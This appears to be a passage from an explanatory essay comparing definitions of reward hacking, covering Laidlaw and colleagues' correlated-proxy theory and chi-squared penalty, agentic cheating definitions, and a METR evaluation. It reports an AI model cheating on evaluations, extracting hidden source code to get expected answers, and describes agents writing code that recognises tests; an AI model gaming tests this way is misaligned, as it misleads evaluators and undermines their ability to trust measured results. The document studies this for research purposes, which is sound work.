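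*Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* defines a *correlated proxy* as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for it. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars are rewarded for average traffic speed as a proxy for short journeys. The two are correlated when humans drive. Cars trained on this reward block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway speeds up while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

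The new definition distinguishes cases that hackability treats alike. In the earlier example, three actions have true returns of 0, 1 and 2. If the base policy picks at random, the proxy 0, 1, 1 has a correlation of 0.87 with the true reward. It isn't hackable, because the worst policy that is optimal for it gets a true return of 1, the same as picking at random. The proxy 2, 1, 0 doesn't count as a proxy. But if the base policy already takes the third action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its true return is 1.7. The proxy 0, 1, 1 is then hackable, because an agent could switch to always taking the second action, which has a true return of only 1. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on what its users would otherwise have done.

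Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how far the policy's visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² = 4, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

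χ² divergence becomes large when a model makes rare events common, whereas KL divergence can stay small. When the language model with heavy-tailed scores raises the probability of its one-in-a-billion answers to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is 0.013 but χ² is about 1,000. In the experiments, a χ² penalty prevented hacking in all five environments.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | With χ² penalty |
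|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column slightly overstates the method's performance, because it reports results for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which designers can't normally observe. In the chatbot experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' work. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack this model too, so it was also a proxy.

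### Definitions for agents that cheat

Language models now work as agents that write and run code, and recent definitions for this setting are often stated in words rather than mathematics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting a flawed environment, such as a bug, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), some agents could read a policy that defines reward hacking as any approach that gets a passing score "without implementing a correct, general solution".

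This definition and Laidlaw's can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose an agent can't solve a programming task, so it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The written policy clearly counts this as reward hacking, but Laidlaw's definition doesn't if the true reward counts only correct programs, because the agent then does no worse than a base policy that fails without cheating.

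An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can depend on the definition of cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as improving one's result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

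| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of the three figures puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR didn't consider any of them robust.

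The figures measure different things. Counting cheating as failure estimates what the model achieves within the rules, though it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Counting it as success estimates how often the model passes by any means. Discarding the attempts resembles exception-barring, despite looking neutral, because it keeps only the cases that cause no trouble. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. A more precise definition of cheating wouldn't remove the need to choose what to measure.

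### Are the new definitions better?

A theorem prompted Laidlaw's definition, which therefore does better on the test of origin than most definitions in alignment research. The theorem was true, but it showed that hardly anything useful satisfied the old concept. In Lakatos, by contrast, a counterexample usually shows that a conjecture is false. The "benign" category is closer to his pattern because it separates out cases in which the correlation vanishes but the goal keeps improving, which a definition based on correlation alone would count as real failures.

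The proofs need only some of the new concepts. Laidlaw's guarantee uses correlation under the base policy and χ² because together they limit how far the proxy can diverge from the true reward. The proof does not need the label "hacking" for results that fall below the base policy. Kwa's theorems need the tail conditions, but probability theorists already had those.

Researchers have reused the experimental set-up with a gold model more than any definition. Laidlaw and colleagues adopted it, as did Aouad and colleagues. They still disagree about what counts as failure:

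| Source | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one |
| Karwowski and colleagues | The true return ends below its peak |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The true return ends below the base policy's |
| Kwa and colleagues | Extreme optimisation does no better than the base model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Raising the proxy further lowers the true reward |

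A chatbot that improves greatly and then loses half its gains fails by Karwowski's standard but not by Laidlaw's. Both standards are reasonable, but anyone who reports a rate of reward hacking has to say which one they used.

On the subject test, the revised definitions are closer to Goodhart's maxim than hackability was. Unlike hackability, Laidlaw's definition requires the proxy to have tracked the goal beforehand, and the curves of Gao and colleagues show how well that relationship holds as optimisation increases. The maxim itself was loose, because in the benign case the statistical regularity collapses, as Goodhart's wording predicts, but using the measure as a target still works.

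The theorems also leave out the reactions of banks and borrowers that were central to Goodhart's example. In all of them, the proxy and the true reward are fixed, and optimisation only moves the system to places where they disagree. The METR evaluation is closer to Goodhart's case because the system under test looked for ways around the measurement. No theorem discussed here predicts when a system will do that.
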